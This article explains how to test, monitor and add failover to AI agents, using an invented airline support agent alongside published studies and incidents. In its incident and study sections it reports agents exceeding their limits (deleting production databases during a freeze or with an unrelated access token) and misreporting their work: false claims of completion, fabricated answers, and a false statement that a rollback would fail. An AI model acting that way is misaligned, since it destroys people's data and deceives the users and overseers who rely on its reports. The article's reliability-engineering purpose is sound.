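# Making AI agents reliable: edge-case testing, real-time error detection and failover

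## How an agent run fails, and what testing, detection and failover each do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software, reading the result and choosing the next action, repeating these steps until it finishes or something stops it. Three kinds of work make agents more reliable. Testing puts the agent in rare or dangerous situations before release, when mistakes do less harm. Detection monitors runs in progress for signs that one is going wrong. Failover switches to a backup model, tool, data store or person when the usual one fails. It is one of several responses to failure, which also include retrying, undoing damage and stopping safely. Much of this comes from dependable computing, an older engineering field that studies how systems keep working when their parts break.

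An airline might use an AI support agent to change bookings and issue refunds. A customer asks to move from a morning flight to an evening one. The agent finds the booking, checks the fare rules, finds a seat and calls the booking tool. The tool returns "success", but the booking has not changed. The agent tells the customer the change has gone through. Nothing has crashed, and nobody at the airline knows of a problem until the customer arrives for the evening flight and has no seat.

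### The parts of an agent

The model generates text, including requests to call a tool. The harness is the software around the model that builds its context (the text it works from at each step), calls the tools, keeps state and enforces limits. The harness can be at fault even when the model works correctly, and a test of "the agent" always tests both together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes.

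The tools are ordinary programs that do things such as change a booking or refund a card. Many agents reach their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server offers tools, each with a name and a description of the input it accepts, and the model chooses when to call them. Downloads of the protocol's developer kits had passed 400 million a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

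A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final answer or stop. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results in that run. In the airline case, the trajectory looks fine throughout. Anthropic uses almost the same example to distinguish the trajectory from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

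The airline and its figures are invented. It has 10,000 agent runs a day, each with about 20 steps, and 2% of runs fail, or 200 a day. If a run needs all N of its steps to be correct, and each is correct independently with probability p, the run succeeds with probability p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as a baseline to show how errors accumulate. With p at 0.99, a 20-step run would fail about 18% of the time, and a 2% failure rate requires p to be roughly 0.999. Real runs depart from the formula in both directions, since an agent can recover from a mistake and one mistake can also make the next more likely.

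### Faults, errors and failures

Wang and colleagues borrow three terms from dependable computing. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure occurs when that state leads the system to fall short of its task or break its rules. (An "error message" usually reports a fault.) In the airline case, the fault lies in the booking tool, which returned "success" without saving anything. The error is the false entry in the agent's context that the evening flight is booked. The failure comes when the run ends with the old booking in place and the customer misinformed. Checking the booking record before the run ended would have exposed the error and prevented harm to the customer.

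This fault is a false success, meaning that a tool reports a change that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the same term for an agent's claim to have finished a task that the records show is unfinished. Agents made such claims in 45% of the 393 failed runs in the simulated airline domain of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Agents can make these claims even when the tools work correctly. In a second set of tasks that Advani examined, agents often read records, changed nothing and still reported success. Because the two faults have different remedies, it helps to keep "false success" for the tool's report and call the agent's version a false claim of completion.

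### Explicit and silent faults

An explicit fault produces a timeout or an error message, while a silent fault returns a well-formed but wrong result. A false success is a silent fault, which makes it much harder for an agent to handle than an explicit one.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks while software between the agent and its tools introduced a single fault. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the 58.8% overstates detection, because the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no fault. Adding a line to the prompt that told the agent to check each result did not improve detection.

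*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper split, from tests that forced an agent to call a tool and always gave it an unusable answer. Most of the results come from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the main prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool's status field read "error". When the field read "ok" but the tool had blanked out the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, meaning that the model asserted a value it did not have or gave a false reason for withholding one. Changing the prompt to make the model first declare whether the retrieval had worked did help, cutting dishonest answers across all fault types from 14.1% to under 1%.

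The two findings on prompting are probably compatible, although they seem to conflict. Most of the answers that Sethi and colleagues supplied were visibly defective, with garbled characters or a missing field, whereas the wrong values in Kraishan's trials looked correct. The airline's "success" also looks correct, so a more careful reader would find nothing odd in it.

Whether a fault is explicit also depends on which part of the system receives the error message. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* describes two kinds of error in MCP. A tool error comes back as a normal result with the flag isError set to true, and the model can read it and adapt. A protocol error never reaches the model. Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors* gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. If the tool returns the rejection as a protocol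 error, the harness detects the failure but the model doesn't receive the reason. The code editor Cursor, for example, typically sent the same call with the same outdated year three times. The accepted remedy was to classify such rejections as tool errors. Neither classification helps with a false success, because the tool's own code has to set the flag, and that code has treated the booking as saved.

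### How long a fault lasts

A transient fault passes by itself, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a permanent one lasts until someone repairs it. How long a fault lasts determines whether retrying is worthwhile. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a test environment with nine types of tool fault that differ in this way. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on half of all retries, so three retries would get past them about seven times in eight. Denied permissions and missing files failed on every retry, and corrupted results stayed corrupted in the same way.

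Duration and visibility vary independently. The table gives invented examples for the airline.

| | Explicit | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The booking service times out once during a busy minute | A seat map shows a seat that another customer bought seconds ago |
| Intermittent | One of two booking servers rejects every request, and calls reach it at random | One of two booking servers returns "success" without saving |
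| Permanent | The airline has retired the tool, and every call returns "not found" | An update has swapped two fare fields, so every quoted fee is wrong |

Agents go wrong in the cases in the right-hand column. In the runs where Kaynar and colleagues had a tool return partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of cases, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. They use the term "silent ingestion" for an agent accepting bad data on first contact and building on it. When the agent was refused permission, it mostly reported the failure honestly instead. Retrying is sensible, but an agent has no reason to retry when a fault looks like a result.

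### Edge cases and high-risk situations

An edge case is a rare but legitimate condition that the agent should handle, such as a ticket that spans two airlines and was partly paid for with a voucher. A high-risk situation is one in which a mistake has severe consequences, however common the situation is. An airline's agent routinely issues refunds, for example, and each one moves money. Refunding the voucher ticket is both an edge case and a high-risk situation, but a team that looks only for edge cases will neglect ordinary refunds.

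*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) turns the distinction into two measurements, how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the breach is. Its safety score is one minus the product of the two, with a minor breach weighted 0.25 and a serious one 1.0. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 10% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.975, as one that breaks a serious rule in 2.5%. These are very different agents for the airline, which is a good reason to look at both factors as well as the score. The paper also leaves safety out of its overall reliability average, because good behaviour in 99% of tasks would hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

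### Why agents differ from ordinary software

An agent may act differently each time it runs, even with the same input and the same records, whereas a conventional booking program normally does the same thing. When Kraishan ran the same model twice on the same task with no fault, the two runs left the records in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Not every difference is a failure, since two runs can pick different but equally acceptable seats. Still, one passed test is weak evidence that an agent will pass again. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time.

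Retries are less predictable too. Conventional services often use an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model rewrites the request for each retry, so the wording may change. Suppose the airline's harness computes the key from the text of the request. If the first request times out and the model adds a mention of an aisle seat to the second, the keys won't match, and the service may treat the retry as a second change.

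Ordinary integrity checks detect only corruption that occurs after a program saves a record. An agent's notes can pass these checks and still be false, because their correctness depends on where they came from and what they mean. For example, an agent may save "Evening flight confirmed" when no flight was confirmed, and a later run may rely on it. A careless summary can also turn "not checked" into "verified". Correcting the agent's memory also does not undo its actions. If a refund has left the airline's account, it stays paid after the harness returns the agent to an earlier state.

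### What each defence does about the false success

Testing can expose the problem before it affects a customer. The team makes a test copy of the booking tool return "success" without saving, asks the agent for a flight change, and then does an end-state check, which means inspecting the booking record instead of the agent's reply. An agent that relies on the tool's message will fail, and the team can respond by making the harness read the booking back after every change. But a test covers only the faults somebody thought of, in the version of the software that was tested. The booking service may start dropping changes after an update months later. Tests can also miss a fault by chance. An agent that fails a scenario 2% of the time will pass all 20 repetitions about two times in three.

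Detection works on live runs, so it can catch a fault that nobody rehearsed, provided that the detector monitors data that shows the fault. A detector that reads only the conversation has little evidence to use. Advani asked five language models to judge from the trajectory whether customer-service agents had finished their tasks. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random failing run above a random healthy one, and 0.5 is guessing. The models tended to take confident closing language as evidence of completion. A much simpler classifier, trained on word patterns, reached 0.83, and by flagging 10% of runs it caught 72% of the false claims of completion. Half of its flags were false alarms. The share would be higher at the airline, where flagging 10% of runs means 1,000 flags a day. At most 200 of those can be failures, so at least 80% of the flags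 would be false alarms.

Checking the agent's answer against its tool results works better for some faults. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combined such checks with supervision by a stronger model, and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%. One of its checks rejects an answer when none of the main values in it appears in any tool's output. The airline's false success would pass that check because the agent is repeating what the tool returned. Only a comparison with the booking record would reveal the error.

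An alarm also helps only if something acts on it and fixes the problem. An agent or tool had flagged a deviation in 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, but no response fully removed the wrong state. The sample leaves out any run that a good response rescued, so it can't show how often responses work.

Failover is the step that repairs a run, but in the airline case it would not start by itself. A harness that retries after errors would detect no error, and a circuit breaker, which stops calls to a failing service for a while, would count no failed calls. A backup model would also help little if it inherited the same trajectory with the same "success" in it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. It would not have been enough in the rest, mostly because the fault lay in a plan, an instruction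 or a stopping rule that the restored agent would have followed again.

Failover can also do harm when it acts on a misleading signal. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with the reverse of the airline's problem, in which the action takes effect but the agent receives a timeout or an error. If the action was a refund, an immediate retry may pay the customer twice. In either case, it is safer to reconcile first, which means checking the outside system to see whether the action took effect before deciding whether to repeat it.

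## Listing the failures to prepare for

Before writing tests, a team lists the failures it wants to prepare for. Reports of incidents elsewhere show which failures do real damage. Studies of failed runs show where mistakes begin and why nobody stops them. Hazard analysis works backwards from a possible harm, so it can reveal failures that haven't happened yet.

### Incidents at other organisations

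In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data by hand.

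SaaStr's own account gives more of the conditions. The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, eleven of them in capital letters, and Replit's software could not enforce it. The app's preview version used the same database as the live one, which had not occurred to anyone at SaaStr. Then some database queries came back empty, and the agent ran destructive commands. It later wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence about the cause. The untested condition was a surprising result during a freeze, while the agent could still write to live data. A trial on a copy of the database could have shown whether the instructions alone would hold. Replit's main remedy was to separate the development database from the live one, which protects the live data even when an agent ignores an instruction.

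A similar case in April 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

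Railway, which hosted the database, published its own explanation by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. The token also gave access to everything in the account. PocketOS had apparently not tested what the token could do or whether an API deletion could be undone. A trial deletion of an empty volume would have shown both. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

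Less than two weeks earlier, another Railway customer had also lost a volume because deletion had no delay. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The Replit pattern also recurred. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian trade press that an agent had mistaken a production environment for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. An airline can use these cases to ask whether the credential for changing one booking also allows the agent to cancel a thousand, and whether anyone can reverse the cancellations.

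Public collections make these failures easier to find. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on two, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It narrows 3,754 records to 695 in which an agent caused a failure or harm in dealing with people. For coding agents, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a search through 16,586 problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub that found 547 genuine safety issues. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers the next step, reproducing recorded incidents as tests.

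A team should note whether each case hurt anyone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. It counts the Replit deletion as realised, but a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data as only demonstrated, because researchers produced the leak and no customer suffered from it. Both belong on a list, though the demonstration is no evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice. Incidents are good evidence of severity and of the conditions that allowed the harm, but even realised cases provide little evidence of frequency, because people report dramatic losses, rarely report a wrong baggage fee, and don't count the runs that went well.

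### Where errors enter a failed run

Incident reports usually begin with the damage, so Wang and colleagues examined the full trajectories of 95 failed runs from two public collections to find out what came before it. In most of the runs, teams of agents were trying to answer research questions, and a few involved programming. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the final failure, any evidence against the resulting error, and what anyone did about it.

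The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, or around the fourth step of a 20-step run. The visible symptom typically appeared after a further two-thirds of the run. The largest group of faults, 42%, were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent claimed a fact or a check without any basis, or passed a tool a placeholder such as a dummy access key. Agents misread or dropped a result in 11% of runs. Tools and outside systems were at fault in only eight of 95 runs.

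In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure appeared. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

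Noticing a problem didn't help much either. In 17 of the 29 runs with a flagged deviation, the flag came from the erring agent or the agent coordinating the team. The best responses, in four runs, removed only part of the wrong state. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the old plan, so the same loop returned in a slightly different form. This is also why restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs.

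Wang and colleagues also read the trajectories to estimate which safeguards could have caught each error. An independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%, and checking beliefs against the outside system in 43%. They did not rerun the agents with these safeguards in place.

One run from outside the sample shows how small mistakes combine. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up. It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done and the account still renamed. Only the renaming and the message had changed anything outside the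 agent, and an alarm for long waits would have caught neither in time. The airline's agent might make a similar mistake by editing the passenger's name on a booking to match the name in the chat.

The study also found a failure in the harness. In 26 of 58 runs in one set, the model provider's content filter, which blocks text it classifies as unsafe, rejected a call from the coordinating agent and crashed the run. In 25 of the 26, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the collection blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these answers. This result is more reliable than the others because it comes from a plain text search of the logs. The airline could easily test for this failure by blocking one model call and checking what the customer receives.

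### Symptoms and causes

Teams often start from a published taxonomy of failures. One of the best known is MAST, which labels the ways multi-agent systems fail, such as repeating steps, ignoring the task specification or stopping too early. Wang and colleagues applied its labels to their runs and found that they could infer little about a failure's cause from its label. For example, 44 runs fit the label "incorrect verification". Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication and six with a task garbled in a handoff between agents. The rest began with a misread result or a defective brief.

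These causes need different tests. A verifier that approves an invented fare rule needs access to the rule's source, and one that approves the wrong booking needs the customer's original request. MAST is therefore useful as a checklist for finding obvious gaps in the list, but an entry such as "the agent verifies incorrectly" is too vague to test until somebody adds what first went wrong.

### How far the findings carry over to the airline

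Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to annotate the 95 runs in their study, and they report no check of how often people would agree with its annotations. In the 88 runs where human labels of the decisive step were available for comparison, Claude's result was within one step of the human label 59% of the time. The sample was not random, and it came from older multi-agent systems, while the airline has a single agent. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides almost no evidence about double refunds or lost bookings.

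The timing of errors was different in a collection closer to the airline's work. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three people annotate each of 400 failed customer-service runs from tau2-bench. The decisive errors often came in the middle of the run or later, since an agent in this kind of work gathers information from the customer before acting. The findings differ partly because the two studies used different definitions. Qi and colleagues marked the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, which can come sooner. But the difference in tasks probably matters too, so the airline should place some of its test disturbances just before a refund or a booking change.

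The two studies broadly agree that agents neglect evidence. In the customer-service runs, 46.3% of decisive errors contradicted something already in the trajectory, such as a tool's result, and 52.4% contradicted the task's instructions. In 50 failed runs from other collections, Qi and colleagues also found 331 errors that had not decided the outcome, 62% of which the agents later repaired. A list of every error would therefore consist largely of ones that agents fix themselves, so it makes more sense to list failures that reach a customer or a record.

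### Hazard analysis of the refund tool

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that treats an accident as a control problem, in which some part of the system gave a command that was unsafe in the circumstances. This can happen even when every component works as designed. *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (Niño, 2026) combines STPA with chaos engineering, which disturbs a system on purpose to learn how it responds, and applies both to a bank's conversational agent. The same steps work for the airline's refund tool.

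The team begins with an unacceptable loss, in this case the airline paying out money it does not owe. It then looks for a hazard, which is a system state that could lead to that loss. One hazard is that the agent can still issue refunds when its record of past refunds on a booking differs from the payment service's record.

Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The agent and its harness are the controller, and the refund call is their command, which the payment service carries out. The tool's replies are the feedback. The agent uses them to work out what the customer has already received, so it gets this wrong if a reply is missing or incorrect.

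STPA lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and the team now checks the refund call against each.

| How the command is unsafe | Example with the refund tool |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The airline cancels a flight and the agent issues no refund |
| Given when it causes harm | The payment service has already paid, and the agent issues the refund again |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the cancellation goes through, so the customer has both the money and the seat |
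| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent refunds two of the four passengers on a booking and ends the run |

The team works out what could cause each unsafe action. The agent might issue a second refund because the payment service paid the first one but its reply never arrived. Niño identifies a similar hazard at the bank, where a slow connection could make one layer of software time out while the agent still tries to commit the transaction.

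The last step is to turn the cause into a hypothesis that a test can disprove, such as "if the payment service pays a refund but its reply times out, the agent does not issue a second one." In a test copy, the payment service records the refund and holds back its reply until the harness gives up waiting. The agent passes if the payment record shows exactly one refund for the right amount and the customer receives an accurate account of it. A single refund with a message saying that it did not go through is a failure. The success criterion has to be this exact. Niño's slow-connection test passes if "all functionalities work well" in the agent's logs and the bank's systems, which leaves too much to the judgement of whoever reads them.

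STPA is most useful for finding failures in which no component breaks. In another of Niño's tests, a user remarks that if they save $500 this month, they will buy a $2,000 laptop. The agent fails if it makes the purchase. An airline customer might similarly write, "If the refund is over £200, I'll cancel." An agent that cancels immediately does harm even though every tool works, and a team that asked only which components might fail would not have listed this failure. The presentation illustrates the method but gives no count of the failures it uncovered. It is unclear whether STPA finds more than experienced staff would in an afternoon's discussion, and its results depend on how well the analysts know the business.

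### Ranking the list

Before ranking the failures, the team should check its list for gaps. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends sorting failures into three classes, each with a named owner: tool and model failures, coordination failures between agents, and changes in a business process that the agent doesn't account for. AWS considers the process changes the easiest to miss, because every system still looks healthy. For example, the airline's finance team might start requiring approval for large refunds while the agent keeps telling customers they will receive them within the hour.

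The table ranks eight failures for the airline by severity, then by how hard they are to reverse, then by how hard they are to see. Frequency only breaks ties. The ratings and frequencies are invented, and the frequencies add up to the airline's 200 failed runs a day, with each run counted once.

| Rank | Failure | Frequency | Severity | Reversibility | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent cancels many bookings with a credential that allows too much | Less than once a year | Very high | Partial, from backups | Obvious within minutes |
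| 2 | The agent says it has made a change that it never attempted | 90 a day | High | Only before departure | Silent |
| 3 | The booking tool returns "success" without saving | 8 a day | High | Only before departure | Silent |
| 4 | The agent cancels or changes a booking without clear consent | 5 a day | High | Only until someone else buys the seat | The customer sees a confirmation |
| 5 | The agent issues a second refund after a timeout | 2 a day | Medium | Difficult, as the money has gone | Silent until staff check the accounts |
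| 6 | The agent misreads or invents a fare rule | 65 a day | Medium | Partial, as the airline may have to honour it | Silent |
| 7 | The harness sends a stock answer after a model call fails | 10 a day | Low | Easy | Looks like a normal reply |
| 8 | The agent loops or waits until it reaches a limit | 20 a day | Low | Easy | The harness records the stop |

Some of the ratings have outside support. The figure of 90 runs a day in the second row comes from applying Advani's finding that agents falsely claimed completion in 45% of failed airline runs. *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking* (Gatemand, 2026) reports a complaint similar to the fourth row, that American Airlines' rebooking AI moved passengers off flights they could still make. An invented fare rule rates as medium rather than low because courts and regulators have made businesses pay for policies their chatbots made up,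 as *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes.

Reversibility and visibility have their own columns because harm is often both permanent and unnoticed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 68% of the cases where reports described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Of the cases where they described recovery, 40% were unrecoverable. Somebody thought these cases worth reporting, so the percentages probably overstate how bad a typical mistake is.

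Multiplying frequency by severity would give a very different order. With the severity weights of Rabanser and colleagues, in which medium counts as 0.5, the misread fare rule would rise to second place with a score of 32.5. The mass cancellation would come last, with a score below 0.003 even at the full weight of 1.0. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem in their own scoring by treating any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. The airline can similarly require a test for every failure of high or very high severity, however rare, and use frequency to decide how to divide the remaining effort.

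For a new agent, the frequency column is the least reliable. Before release, the team can roughly estimate the proportions of different tool faults from bug reports in public tool repositories. After release, it can replace those estimates with counts from its own runs. These counts will be too low for silent failures unless someone checks a random sample of apparently successful runs against the booking and payment records. AWS also recommends adding a test after each production incident and reviewing the scenarios every quarter.

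## Writing edge-case and high-risk scenarios

Each failure on the airline's ranked list needs at least one scenario, a test that specifies the starting state, the request, the disturbance and the rule for judging the outcome. Most of the work goes into the starting state and the rule, because someone has to decide in advance what the records should look like after the test.

### The fields of a scenario

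*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines a test task by a request in plain language, an initial state, a set of tools and a verifier function. The verifier compares the state before and after the run and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Scenarios for an airline's agent also include a simulated customer, normally a second language model told what the customer knows and wants. Tests of rare or dangerous situations add a disturbance and a list of forbidden actions. Here is one scenario written out in full.

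| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | It is Tuesday 3 March. One booking holds two seats, for Ana and Ben Ruiz, on a flight on 12 March. They paid £480, with £300 on a card ending 4417 and £180 from a voucher. Cancelling costs £40 per passenger, which the airline keeps from the card refund. Voucher money goes back to the voucher. |
| Request | "We can't make our flight on the 12th. Please cancel it and refund us." |
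| Simulated user | Ana, who gives the booking code only when the agent asks for it. She asks twice for the whole refund in cash, then accepts the rules. |
| Tools | Look up a booking, look up fare rules, cancel a passenger, refund a card, credit a voucher, hand over to staff. All of them act on a test copy. |
| Disturbance | After the agent quotes the refund, Ana says that only Ben can't travel. |
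| Forbidden actions | Cancelling anything before Ana agrees to the amounts; cancelling Ana's seat, even if the agent restores it; refunding another card; paying out voucher money in cash |
| Rule for passing | Ben's seat has the status "cancelled" and Ana's is still "confirmed". The payment record shows one card refund of £110 and one voucher credit of £90. No other record has changed. The agent's last message gives both amounts correctly. |

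Ben's share is half of each payment, so the card refund is £150 less the £40 fee. The rule for passing mostly checks the end state. Rabanser and colleagues describe the same approach in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, where an agent succeeds only if the final database matches a target state. Checking a single record is weaker. In one of Gupta's sample tasks, the agent has to book the cheaper of two London to Paris flights for a passenger called Bob, and the verifier checks only for a confirmed reservation in his name on that flight. An agent that booked both flights would pass, so the airline's rule also requires that nothing else has changed.

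Forbidden actions need a separate check of the tool log, because the final records may not show them. If the agent cancels both seats and then rebooks Ana, the final booking looks right, but on a full flight another customer could have taken her seat in between. Some actions also can't be undone. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists examples from simulated airline runs. In one, the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. In another, the agent could not reverse a purchase on the wrong card.

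The disturbance comes just before the cancellation because mistakes matter most there. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that actions that change records made up only 14–18% of steps in tau-bench runs. In airline runs with Claude Sonnet 4, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since lookups can't alter the records that decide whether a run passes.

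### Where edge cases come from

The limits in the airline's rules are an easy source of edge cases. If customers can cancel for free within 24 hours of buying, the team tests cancellations at 23 hours 59 minutes, exactly 24 hours, and 24 hours 1 minute. Writing the middle case may reveal that nobody has decided whether a cancellation at exactly 24 hours is free, which is worth knowing before an agent has to interpret the policy. Another good boundary to test is a refund that comes to exactly zero after the fee.

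Varying data formats produces other edge cases. "03/04" means 3 April to a customer in London and March 4 to one in New York, and a name may have an accent in the chat but not in the booking. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a later version of 𝜏-bench, also tests phone calls by simulating callers on noisy lines. An agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code and can't identify the caller, or background noise drowns out the "yes" that confirms a cancellation and the agent keeps asking. The best voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% under realistic conditions.

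Once the agent is in use, the team can replay runs that went wrong. It restores the records to their state at the start of the run, removes personal details and sends the same request to the new version of the agent. The customer's recorded replies are harder to reuse, because they stop making sense as soon as the agent asks a different question. It works better to turn the recording into a brief for a simulated user, including what the customer misunderstood and when they changed their mind.

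A language model can also write hundreds of scenarios quickly, but a person still has to check the answers. *ATBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 agent trajectories for safety testing, was generated and filtered automatically, and then five reviewers inspected every trajectory. They reversed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five trajectories, but the filtering was not good enough for the more detailed labels. Answers for an airline's scenarios need the same checking because its rules for passing are also detailed, down to the pound.

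### Combining conditions

Ordinary conditions can also make an edge case when they coincide. The table lists six conditions for a cancellation, each with three values.

| Condition | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to departure | Over a week | Under 24 hours | Already departed |
| Payment | Card | Voucher | Card and voucher |
| Travellers | One adult | Two adults | Adult and child |
| Airline | This one | A partner | Both |
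| Fare | Flexible | Fee to cancel | Non-refundable |
| Customer | Clear from the start | Corrects a detail midway | Demands an exception |

Six conditions with three values each can be combined in 3^6 = 729 ways, and someone would have to work out the right outcome for each. Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each condition occur at least once with every value of each other condition. Six conditions form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 135 combinations to cover. A single test covers 15 of them, one from each pair.

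Covering every pair takes at least nine tests, because any two conditions have nine combinations. Thirteen tests are enough. Each test can be written as six digits, one for each row of the table. The thirteen tests are 000000, 011112 and its five rotations (201111, 120111 and so on), and 022221 and its five rotations. For any two positions, they contain all nine pairs of digits. For instance, 011112 describes a customer who leaves in over a week, paid by voucher for two adults on a partner airline, has to pay a fee to cancel, and demands an exception.

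Testers call such a set a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that generate one, including ACTS and PICT. A tool is useful when some combinations can't occur, for example if the partner airline sells only refundable fares. Deleting an impossible test would also remove the other pairs in it, so the team has to generate a new set without the impossible combinations.

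Pairwise tests can miss failures that need three or more conditions at once. The six conditions have 540 three-way combinations, and each test covers 20, so 13 tests can cover at most 260. An agent might mishandle a ticket on both airlines, paid for partly with a voucher, less than 24 hours before departure, and this set doesn't test that combination.

How much this matters depends on how many failures have such complicated causes. NIST, the US standards agency, found across a range of applications that one or two conditions triggered most failures, and that progressively fewer failures required three or more. It reports that tests covering every combination of four to six conditions found all the faults that exhaustive testing did. At the airline, four-way coverage would take at least 81 tests, and six-way coverage would take all 729. A reasonable compromise is pairwise coverage overall,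 plus all 27 combinations of the three conditions that determine a refund (time, payment and fare). But NIST's evidence comes from conventional software. An agent also reacts to the wording and order of messages, which the table hardly represents, so it isn't clear that the pattern holds for agents.

### Requests that mean the same thing

Each of those tests still needs a known correct answer. Metamorphic testing avoids some of this work by checking whether related inputs give consistent results, without needing the right result for any of them. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines a metamorphic relation as a property of a program that involves at least two inputs and their outputs. For the airline's agent, the output that matters is the end state. "Cancel Ben's seat on the 12th" and "Ben can't fly on the 12th, so please take him off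 the booking" must leave the same booking and payment records, even if the agent calls different tools.

Gupta lists several ways to vary a request while keeping its meaning. A tester can replace words with synonyms, paraphrase the whole request, reorder its conditions, or split it into two instructions. The result should also stay the same if the tester changes the date format, adds irrelevant information, or includes a mid-task correction, as long as the customer ends up asking for the same thing. It is easy to change the meaning by accident. For example, on Tuesday 3 March, "next Thursday" could mean the 5th or the 12th, so an agent is right to ask which date the customer means.

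Some useful relations predict a difference instead. If Ana's and Ben's names are swapped in the request, the agent should cancel the other person's seat. Under the airline's fare rules, cancelling later should never increase the refund.

A metamorphic test can't detect an agent that makes the same mistake both times, such as applying the wrong fee to both versions. Gupta's formal definition is even weaker, since for most relations it requires only that the verifier reach the same verdict on both runs, so two failures satisfy it. A single mismatch also doesn't show that the wording caused it, because Kraishan's repeated runs of identical requests often left different records. The team has to run both versions several times and compare how often each passes.

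Gupta tried these variations on 20 simulated tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each ran in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step in which the model criticises its failed attempts. Each model ran every task twice in each design at each of three levels of rewording, both with and without tool faults, for a total of 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs on particular fault types brought the overall total to 1,280.

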